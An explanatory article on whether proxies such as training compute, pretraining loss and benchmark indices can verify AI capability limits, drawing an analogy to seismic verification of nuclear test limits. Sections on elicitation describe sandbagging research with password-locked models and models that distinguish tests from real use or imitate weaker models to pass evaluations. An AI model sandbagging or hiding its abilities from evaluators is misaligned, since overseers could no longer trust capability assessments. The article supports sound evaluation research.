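# Verifying AI Capability Limits Through Proxy Measurements

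## Capability limits and the measurements proposed to check them

A capability limit is the maximum level of ability that a rule or agreement allows an artificial intelligence (AI) system to have. No instrument measures everything an AI system can do, but developers and regulators can observe narrower quantities, such as how much computation went into building the system, how well it predicts text, or how it scores on a set of tests. These are proxy measurements, which are easy to observe and which people use to infer capabilities they cannot observe directly. Several proposals from late 2026 would hold the most advanced systems below agreed levels of capability and use a few proxy measurements to check compliance. Whether these measurements can show that a system is below a limit is still an open question.

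Direct testing is nearly enough for software with one job. The evaluator of a program that looks for fractures in X-rays knows what goes in, what should come out and what counts as an error. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that general-purpose systems are harder to test because these conditions are missing. Without a specified task, evaluators can't define what the test should cover, so they aim at loose targets such as "reasoning" and use tasks that often have little in common with what people do with the system. The possible harms are also open-ended, and *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, concludes that nobody can assume an aggregate test will reveal them all. Regulators therefore have to infer a system's untested capabilities and harms from a few measurements.

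### The debate of late 2026

Rules that depend on measured capability existed before 2026. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The foundation Open Philanthropy pointed out that commitments of the form "if a model can do this, the developer must do that" rely on accurate evaluations. In 2026 the heads of leading companies began asking for limits on the whole field.

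On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Six technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September, under which companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and meet regularly to develop standards (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published the company's record of how well its successive models predict text and proposed common limits based on that measure and others. On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation that included speed limits on AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman called for evolving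 limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), with Anthropic's own figures and a list of drawbacks.

Pachocki, Altman and Brockman want ceilings on capability, while Amodei is mainly concerned with how fast it rises. Both kinds of limit require measuring capability. A limit on speed requires a measurement at the start of the period and another at the end, and an error in either makes the result wrong. Other proposals restrict what goes into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research; ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats this as the most representative case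 for pacing so far. An inspector can check a cap on computing power directly, but claiming that the cap also keeps capability below a certain level requires an inference.

### How a model is made, and where each reading comes from

Developers build a model in stages, and each measurement becomes available at a particular stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes the sequence.

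In pretraining, the first stage of training, a neural network (in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers) processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. After each mistake, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a broad range of information but has had little training in carrying out tasks for a user.

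Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the only proposed measurement available before the model exists. A developer can estimate it from the planned model size and amount of data, then measure it during training.

Pretraining loss becomes available once there is a model to test. The developer takes text that it kept out of the training data and records the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that in fact came next. For a text of $N$ tokens,

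$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{all earlier tokens}).$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one would have a loss of zero, though real text is never that predictable. Pachocki calls this quantity log-perplexity, and other writers call it cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

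Post-training then teaches the base model to perform tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, judging them by human preference or, in mathematics and programming, by an automatic check. Distillation is an inexpensive variant in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, which would add very little to a count of training compute.

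Finally, the developer builds the model into a system. Software called scaffolding connects the model to tools such as a web browser and lets it plan and act over many steps. The system may also generate a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more computation at each use but often solves problems that a quick answer would get wrong.

Scores on tasks and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme) generally come from this end of the process. A capability index combines many of these scores into one number. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how a statistical technique called item response theory places models and benchmarks on a common scale of difficulty, so an analyst can estimate a model's position even if it has taken only some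 of the tests.

| Reading | When it first exists | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training as an estimate, during training as a count | Better methods and data for the same compute; tools; longer reasoning at the time of use |
| Pretraining loss | During and after pretraining | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, tools, longer reasoning |
| Capability index | After post-training | Abilities that none of its benchmarks covers; later improvements to the system |
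| Scores on chosen tasks | After post-training, often with tools attached | Every other task; better ways of using the same model |

An early reading of the loss can help prevent a crossing because the developer can still cancel a planned run or stop after pretraining. A task score arrives only when the finished model is already on the company's machines, where staff can use it and thieves can try to steal it. But loss is a less direct measure of the capabilities that the limit is meant to restrict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that capability gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, both of which happen after the developer has read the loss. The report's evidence ends in December 2025, and the balance has since shifted somewhat. The losses that OpenAI published fall steeply during 2026, so pretraining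 is again contributing a good deal. A limit has to hold whether the next gains come from pretraining or from later stages, since nobody can be sure which it will be.

Some proposed measurements describe the AI lab rather than the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes three: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These can indicate that capability may soon rise faster, but not whether a particular model exceeds a capability limit.

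### Narrow limits, broad limits and abilities nobody has identified

How much a reading has to establish depends on what the limit is meant to keep out.

A narrow limit concerns one named task, so an assessor can design a test around it. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name such tasks in advance. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The forum describes an exercise in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, with and without access to the model, and the assessor measures how much the model raises their success rate. The simulation is a proxy task, a safe or cheap task whose result stands in for a dangerous or costly one. People can disagree about how closely the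 simulation resembles the real task, but they know which task it is meant to represent.

A broad limit concerns general intelligence. The statement by Altman and Brockman, for example, would limit "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", but it gives no number or unit. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and wants to use it alongside other evaluations. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman described the proposal as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. One detail is how to add up an uneven set of abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current systems as "jagged", meaning that they can excel at a difficult benchmark and fail at something basic. To say whether such a system is above or below a given level of general intelligence, someone must decide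 how much each strength and weakness counts, and two sensible ways of counting may give opposite answers.

The most demanding purpose of a capability limit is to prevent abilities that nobody has yet identified. Extrapolating from OpenAI's figures, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but he says he does not know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". An assessor cannot build a proxy task for such an ability. A general quantity like loss is appealing in large part because a developer can measure it without first deciding what to look for. But the measurement is hard to validate because there is no list of abilities to check it against.

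*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses $\mathcal{K}_{relevant}$ for the behaviours and capabilities that matter in the contexts under assessment, and $\mathcal{K}_{assessed}$ for those that evaluation has adequately characterised. With effort, a narrow limit can be confined to $\mathcal{K}_{assessed}$. A limit on unforeseen abilities is harder to check because it covers whatever is in $\mathcal{K}_{relevant}$ but not in $\mathcal{K}_{assessed}$. The paper also cautions that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

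### Bounds and triggers

Capability here means what a system can do when its user makes a serious effort to get it done, as distinct from what it usually does or is inclined to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* credits Shevlane and colleagues (2023) with separating evaluations of dangerous capabilities from evaluations of a system's tendency to use them harmfully. A model that declines to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Finding out requires elicitation, which includes better prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts.

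When an AI system passes a test, the result sets a lower bound by showing that the system is at least as capable as the test requires. Establishing a capability limit requires an upper bound, a supported claim that the system's capability is no higher than some level. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing their models partly by pointing to upper bounds on the risk.

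Work by METR, a research group in Berkeley, shows how hard these bounds can be to get. METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured in the time a human programmer would need. To bound a model's ability from above and below, it needs some tasks the model can do and some it cannot. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, and that METR's estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The lower end was informative, but the result could not have shown whether the model exceeded a 24-hour limit. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

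Harder tasks would narrow the interval, but an upper bound would still rest on an inference. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes safety evaluation in general as an inference from observed test results to untested conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, which would at worst make a regulator too strict. Missing a dangerous capability is a more serious error for an upper bound, and the report finds that this could happen because models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

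One common precaution is a margin between the measured value and the limit, which allows for error and for later improvement of the same model. Another is to use the measurement only as a trigger, a reading that starts a closer examination but does not itself settle whether a system has crossed the limit. For example, a developer might have to call in outside assessors whenever a model's loss falls below a stated value. That value need not correspond exactly to any dangerous ability, because a false alarm only causes delay and takes up the assessors' time. But if the trigger fails to go off, no one examines the model, so even a measurement used only as a trigger has to change whenever capability does, including when the gain comes from a stage of development that the measurement does not cover.

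## Why failing a test does not prove inability

Suppose an assessor gives a model 300 attempts at a hard task and every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent and the model's true chance of success on each is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

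If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 1%. Medical researchers apply this "rule of three" to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives the rule for samples of more than 30. It warns that seeing no events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

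Failures give an upper bound on a model's success rate, but a low success rate is not inability. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300, since $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$. One success may be enough where a user can easily check each attempt, as with a program that either runs or crashes. The assessor therefore has to make far more attempts than the user will. To be 95% confident that someone making 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of even one success, the assessor needs about 5,800 straight failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses the same problem for models in wide use, where behaviours too rare to appear in a small test may appear over many more queries. It forecasts how the risk grows with the number of queries, assuming that the test queries resemble later ones.

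The arithmetic also requires independent attempts, which published results often lack. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at cases where developers reported zero or nearly zero successes. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Gemini allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity. A reported 0% gives no bound without a count, and none of these counts can simply replace $n$ in the formula, because thirty attempts at one task reveal little about the next task.

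Even a perfectly independent sample covers only the kind of input the assessor sampled. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method for deciding when to stop testing. The tester keeps a running upper bound on the probability that the next input will cause a new kind of failure, and stops when the bound falls below a chosen threshold. This bound holds for inputs drawn at random from the tested distribution, but a person who wants a dangerous result will search for an input that works rather than sample at random.

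*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that a success rate describes the model in combination with how the assessor prompted it, the scoring rule, the threat the assessor had in mind and the sampling method. If a model produces no harmful output in 520 prompts, the size of one well-known benchmark, the upper bound on the success rate for that combination is about 0.57%. The bound does not apply to someone who prompts the model differently.

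### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could have done with better prompts or tools, further training, or more computation. Recent measurements show that it can be large and varies widely from task to task.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 at different inference budgets, which limit the computation a model may use on a task, measured here in tokens. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared scores at budgets typical of published evaluations with scores at larger ones, and let the models submit more than one answer.

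| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
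| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, so its exact size deserves little weight. Scores on the two programming benchmarks hardly changed, partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, and a budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing to the score, but counting the best of a model's several submissions instead of its first raised the share of good answers by about 14 points. A score that barely rises with a larger budget can therefore still rise when the test is changed in another way.

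In some cases the researchers found no ceiling. All ten models tested on a set of hacking exercises were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. A token budget that was adequate for one generation of models may therefore reveal less of what the next can do.

Scaffolding can matter even more. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds each on general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and reading files. On the harder tasks, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures halves the gap. The worst scaffold also came with a different set of tools, which may account for part of the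 difference. This complicates a comparison of scaffolds but matters much less for establishing a capability limit, because a user can change the tools too. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results for the strongest Anthropic model went the other way.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark of buffer overflows, a common type of security flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

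Readers of a published score often cannot tell how much effort produced it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) checked full-text papers on reasoning models and found that only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for elicitation that reaches the score a motivated bad actor could probably reach. It notes that elicitation has no clear stopping point, because there will always be some further way to raise a score. An assessor could put in more effort than any attacker would, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative to be a good use of resources.

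Further training complicates matters because it may teach a model something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for training that makes behaviour already within the model's reach more reliable, and "creation" for training that extends its reach. A higher score after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning does not by itself show which occurred. For a capability limit, this distinction matters less than how much training is needed. If a few days of fine-tuning can take a model from below the limit to above it, a rule based only on the original model gives little protection.

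### Experiments with locked abilities

Assessors normally can't measure the whole elicitation gap, because they don't know what the model could do at its best. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by creating models whose best performance they knew. They trained each model to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to perform like a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, and could score each method by how close it came to the model's performance with the password.

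Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that call for a long written answer, such as programming. Multiple-choice tests took a few hundred examples. Demonstrations that were often wrong left part of the ability hidden, however many the researchers used. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance, unless the demonstrations were too poor.

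*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder version of the problem with a larger model. One team locked abilities, and another tried to find out which of five models had something hidden. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, which could make a low score misleading. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every locked model, but demonstrations of different tasks did not work. The same training sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so the investigators had trouble telling the two kinds apart and classified only two of the five correctly. This matters less for checking a capability limit, because the assessor needs to know how well the model can perform and doesn't have to explain why it performed worse before.

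These results are encouraging for narrow limits, but Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities locked on purpose may be easier to recover than abilities hidden for other reasons. Their locked models also all came from one base model. The method that worked best needs a correct demonstration, which an assessor can write for a familiar type of programming task. But as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, good demonstrations may not exist for superhuman abilities, and an assessor cannot demonstrate an ability that nobody has thought of.

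### Barnett and Thiergart's argument

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. They regard this as a fundamental limitation of judging capability by observed behaviour, and think more thorough testing would not remove it. Their main reason is that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the best a model can do. They add that models can learn from material in the prompt, so a model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks while working on it.

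Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse than their headline claim suggests. If evaluators can get more out of a model than any attacker could, the evaluators' failure is evidence that attackers would fail too. Evaluators may have advantages such as permission to fine-tune the model and access to versions without safety training. These advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or a thief steals them, and a state with enough money and expertise might match the evaluators anyway. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about a system that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

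So the argument refutes an unconditional bound, the claim that a model cannot do something no matter who tries or how. It is weaker against a bound that specifies how much effort someone puts in. Capability limits already involve effort, since "capability" here means what a system can do when its user seriously tries. Regulators would have to specify how serious the attempts must be and whose attempts count.

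### Mahran's partition theory

Barnett and Thiergart address how well evaluators elicit abilities. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that evaluators are also limited by what they themselves can tell apart.

Take all the inputs that an agent might receive, where the agent can be a model or a person, and put two inputs in the same group whenever the agent cannot tell them apart. The groups form a partition. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. The theory has a single axiom, that an agent's reply depends on the input only through what the agent perceives. In symbols,

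$$\beta = E \circ P,$$

where $P$ turns an input into a percept, $E$ turns the percept into a reply, and $\beta$ is the resulting behaviour. It follows that an agent always gives the same reply to two inputs it cannot tell apart.

Suppose an evaluator $A$ tests an examinee $B$ that is at least as sharp, meaning $B$ can distinguish everything $A$ can. Then some function $h$ converts $B$'s percepts into $A$'s, so that $P_A = h \circ P_B$. By applying $h$, $B$ can ignore the extra detail and behave exactly like an agent that perceives no more than $A$ does, which Mahran calls emulation from above. In the reverse case, detection from below, $B$ cannot distinguish two inputs that have no acceptable reply in common, so it gives both the same reply and must fail on at least one.

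Mahran illustrates this with twenty inputs, though four are enough. Each input is a worked solution whose reasoning is either valid or flawed and whose final answer is either 3 or 8. The evaluator sends the examinee a solution but reads only final answers, so the examinee passes if it returns any solution with the same final answer.

| What the examinee can read | Reply to "valid, 3" | Reply to "flawed, 3" | Reply to "valid, 8" | Reply to "flawed, 8" | Result |
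|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | valid, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 8 | valid, 8 | Passes on all four |
| Answer only | valid, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 8 | valid, 8 | Passes on all four |
| Reasoning only | valid, 3 | flawed, 3 | valid, 3 | flawed, 3 | Fails on both 8s |
| Neither | valid, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 | Fails on both 8s |

The top two examinees give identical replies, so the evaluator cannot tell that one of them can follow the reasoning. Passing shows that an examinee can tell a 3 from an 8, which is a lower bound on its ability. The examinee that reads only the reasoning fails, but it can make a distinction that the evaluator cannot, so its failure does not show that it is weaker overall.

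Repeating the questions would not help, because the evaluator would still read only final answers. Adding a second evaluator that reads the reasoning would partly help. An examinee that reads both and shows it would now pass a more demanding test, so the lower bound would rise. But one that reads both and keeps replying with valid solutions would fail on the flawed ones, just as an examinee that reads only answers would. Mahran proves more generally that if one model exactly imitates a weaker one, no evaluator that sees only behaviour can tell them apart, however capable the evaluator is.

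The theory concerns only whether a model can tell inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A program that copies its input back distinguishes every input but cannot solve any of them. The theory can therefore establish only what a model cannot do. If two questions need different answers and a model cannot tell them apart, it will get at least one wrong, so showing that it cannot tell them apart would put an upper bound on what it can do. But a wrong answer shows this only if the model was cooperating.

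Exact imitation is also a strong assumption. Mahran proves that a suitable rule for replying exists, but not that a real model could find or follow it. The model would have to know how the weaker one behaves on every input the evaluator might try. Detection from below is idealised too, because the evaluator is sure to catch a weakness only by trying every input, and an examinee that replies randomly can sometimes pass by luck. The theorem also applies only to a fixed model. Fine-tuning produces a different one, so the experiments by Greenblatt and by Taylor, in which training could recover the locked abilities, do not contradict the theorem.

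If a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) infers inability from behaviour alone, it has to assume that the system performed as well as it could on the test. Someone then has to justify that assumption.

### What strong elicitation can still show

Repeated failure can be good evidence of inability if the model cooperates and the testers make a strong effort. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a way to calculate how good. Suppose that a testing campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a model with an elevated risk and 10% of the time against a model with an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the risk is elevated by nine, since $(1-0.9)/(1-0.1) = 1/9$, and two independent failures divide them by 81. To distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 prompts from half that rate, an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400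 clean prompts, meaning prompts on which the harm does not occur, to provide as much evidence as one failed campaign. A modest benchmark is already useful for more common harms. For a rate of one in 100, again compared with half that rate, 520 clean prompts divide the odds of the higher rate by about 14.

The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and in practice an assessor has to estimate them. One way is to lock abilities on purpose, run the campaign on them and count how often the campaign succeeds. The existing experiments are too small to supply a reliable rate. Taylor and colleagues worked with ten models and say they cannot offer statistical guarantees. Larger experiments could narrow the uncertainty for abilities that assessors know how to lock.

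In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried to get the highest biology and cybersecurity performance they could from a model whose weights the company planned to publish, and compared it with models already available. They judged the additional risk to be small, but acknowledged that they might have fallen short of the model's maximum because their scaffolds and tools were simple, and that random noise in some tests amounted to several percentage points. This is more useful than just reporting that they found nothing, because a critic can see what the researchers tried and propose something better.

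An upper bound inferred from a failed test depends on the testers' tools, budget and expertise, and later testing can overturn it. The better scaffold would have disproved a bound based on GPT-4 Turbo's original 5% score, even though the model had not changed.

Proxy measurements have the same weakness. An analyst who argues that models trained with less than a threshold amount of compute cannot do a task relies on tests that earlier models below that threshold failed. If those tests used small budgets or poor scaffolds, some of the earlier models may have been able to do the task. In that case, the threshold is too high, and counting compute more accurately will not correct it.

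## What a proxy must satisfy to bound a capability

A proxy measurement might put an upper bound on a capability that testers cannot measure directly. Let $m$ be the reading and $c$ the system's capability, with $m$ oriented so that higher readings go with more capability (for pretraining loss, this means adding a minus sign). A regulator who caps the reading at $m^*$ in order to keep capability at or below $c^*$ relies on the claim

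$$P(c > c^* \mid m) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } m \le m^*,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the probability of error that the regulator will accept. The claim has to hold at every permitted reading, because an average over all compliant systems would be too flattering. Most systems are far below any likely limit, while competing developers have reason to build right up to the cap, where an error is most likely.

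To get from a reading to a capability, an analyst fits a curve $f$ to earlier systems whose readings and capabilities are both known. For any system,

$$c = f(m) + r,$$

where the residual $r$ is the amount by which the system beats its prediction. If $f$ never falls as $m$ rises, no compliant system has a predicted capability above $f(m^*)$. If $r$ exceeds some value $q$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the reading, then the claim holds as long as

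$$f(m^*) + q \le c^*.$$

The margin, $c^* - f(m^*)$, therefore has to be at least $q$.

A high correlation between proxy readings and capability does not make $q$ small, because $q$ depends on the systems that deviate most, and correlation describes only the average fit. Suppose past systems' capability scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.97 with the proxy. The residuals still have a standard deviation of $20\sqrt{1-0.97^2}$, or about 5 points. If they are normally distributed, about one system in 50 scores at least 10 points above its prediction. Adding many weak old models to the sample could double the spread of scores and raise the correlation to 0.99 without making the residuals any smaller.

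### A worked margin

Suppose the proxy predicts that a model will score 60, the limit is 75, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 5. To cross the limit, the model would have to score more than three standard deviations above the prediction. If the residuals are normally distributed, the chance of this is about 0.1%.

The 0.1% figure assumes that the analyst knows both the standard deviation and the shape of the distribution. If the analyst fitted a straight line to ten earlier models and estimated the 5-point standard deviation from the same ten, the chance is about 1%, and higher if the new model lies outside their range. If the analyst knows the standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution, the chance could be as high as 10%, by Cantelli's inequality. Experience alone could not justify the 0.1% either. By the rule of three, that would take about 3,000 comparable models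 without a deviation that large, and nobody has built that many frontier models.

Suppose that later training adds 12 points without changing the reading. The expected score is then 72, only 0.6 standard deviations below the limit, and the chance of exceeding the limit rises to about 27%. Twelve points is plausible, because McFadyen and colleagues found an average gain of about that size on FrontierMath from larger token budgets alone. To get back to 0.1%, the regulator would have to cap the predicted score at 48, which leaves 15 points for the residuals and 12 for later training. If the later gain is uncertain, with a mean of 12 points and an independent standard deviation of 5, the cap falls to about 42. These figures are for one capability, and when a limit covers many, a large deviation has many more chances to occur.

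### Six conditions

The inference from reading to capability needs the following conditions.

1. The relation is monotone, meaning that predicted capability never falls as the reading rises. Otherwise a cap could admit systems more capable than those at the limit. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, lists monotonicity among the axioms that determine whether a numerical scale is meaningful, and warns that there may be little theoretical basis for even ordering AI systems by attributes such as intelligence.

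2. The analyst calibrated the relation on systems like the one under judgment. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution*, discuss a similar problem in economics, where researchers use AI to turn text and images into data. If researchers can check a random sample of cases against the truth, they can draw valid conclusions even from a badly biased proxy. Without a random sample, they have to assume that the errors behave in the same way across settings. A regulator cannot draw a random sample of next year's models.

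3. The deviations are bounded. The analyst needs either a largest possible residual or good evidence about how often very large ones occur.

4. No route to the capability bypasses the proxy. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a failure of this kind. International inspectors concentrated on the nuclear facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

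5. The relation stays stable over time. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already expects this condition to fail, since it provides for lowering its compute thresholds as algorithms improve. A relation may also break down because developers deliberately distort the measure.

6. Outsiders can check the reading. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes to verify limits on training compute by tracking AI chips.

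### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In nuclear arms control, a proxy did support a limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974 and observed from 1976, capped underground weapons tests at a yield (explosive energy) of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The two governments planned to check compliance mainly by measuring seismic waves. Explosions of this size were easy to detect and identify, but *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* describes the estimation of their yields as "remarkably contentious".

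The main proxy was body-wave magnitude, $m_b$. Seismologists calculate it from the logarithm of the amplitude of P waves, the first waves to arrive, and average it over many stations. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, gives the general relation between magnitude and yield $Y$ in kilotons:

$$m_b = A + B \log_{10} Y + \text{bias correction}.$$

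The US government kept its own constants secret, but Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote published formulas for the main American test site, in Nevada, and the main Soviet one, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan:

$$\text{Nevada: } m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 \log_{10} Y \qquad \text{Semipalatinsk: } m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 \log_{10} Y$$

The same explosion therefore produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan, and an analyst who applies the wrong site's formula gets the yield badly wrong.

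| Site of a 150-kiloton explosion | Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula | Yield by the Semipalatinsk formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 5.68 | 150 kt | 44 kt |
| Semipalatinsk | 6.08 | 467 kt | 150 kt |

Applying the Nevada formula to a legal Soviet test makes it look like a violation at three times the limit. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous for a cap. If inspectors had used the Semipalatinsk formula to set a maximum magnitude of 6.08 everywhere, a country testing in rock like Nevada's could have set off a 467-kiloton explosion without exceeding it.

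The difference comes from the upper mantle, which is unusually hot under Nevada and weakens P waves that pass through it. American officials had early evidence of the problem. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device, Longshot, on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993).

### The dispute over bias

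When the treaty took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The following year, its scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. If the true bias was 0.35 magnitude units, correcting for half of it would make a 150-kiloton test look like about 250 kilotons. From 1981 until 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine attribute these accusations to the inadequate correction. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, likewise blamed a failure to account for the differences between the sites.

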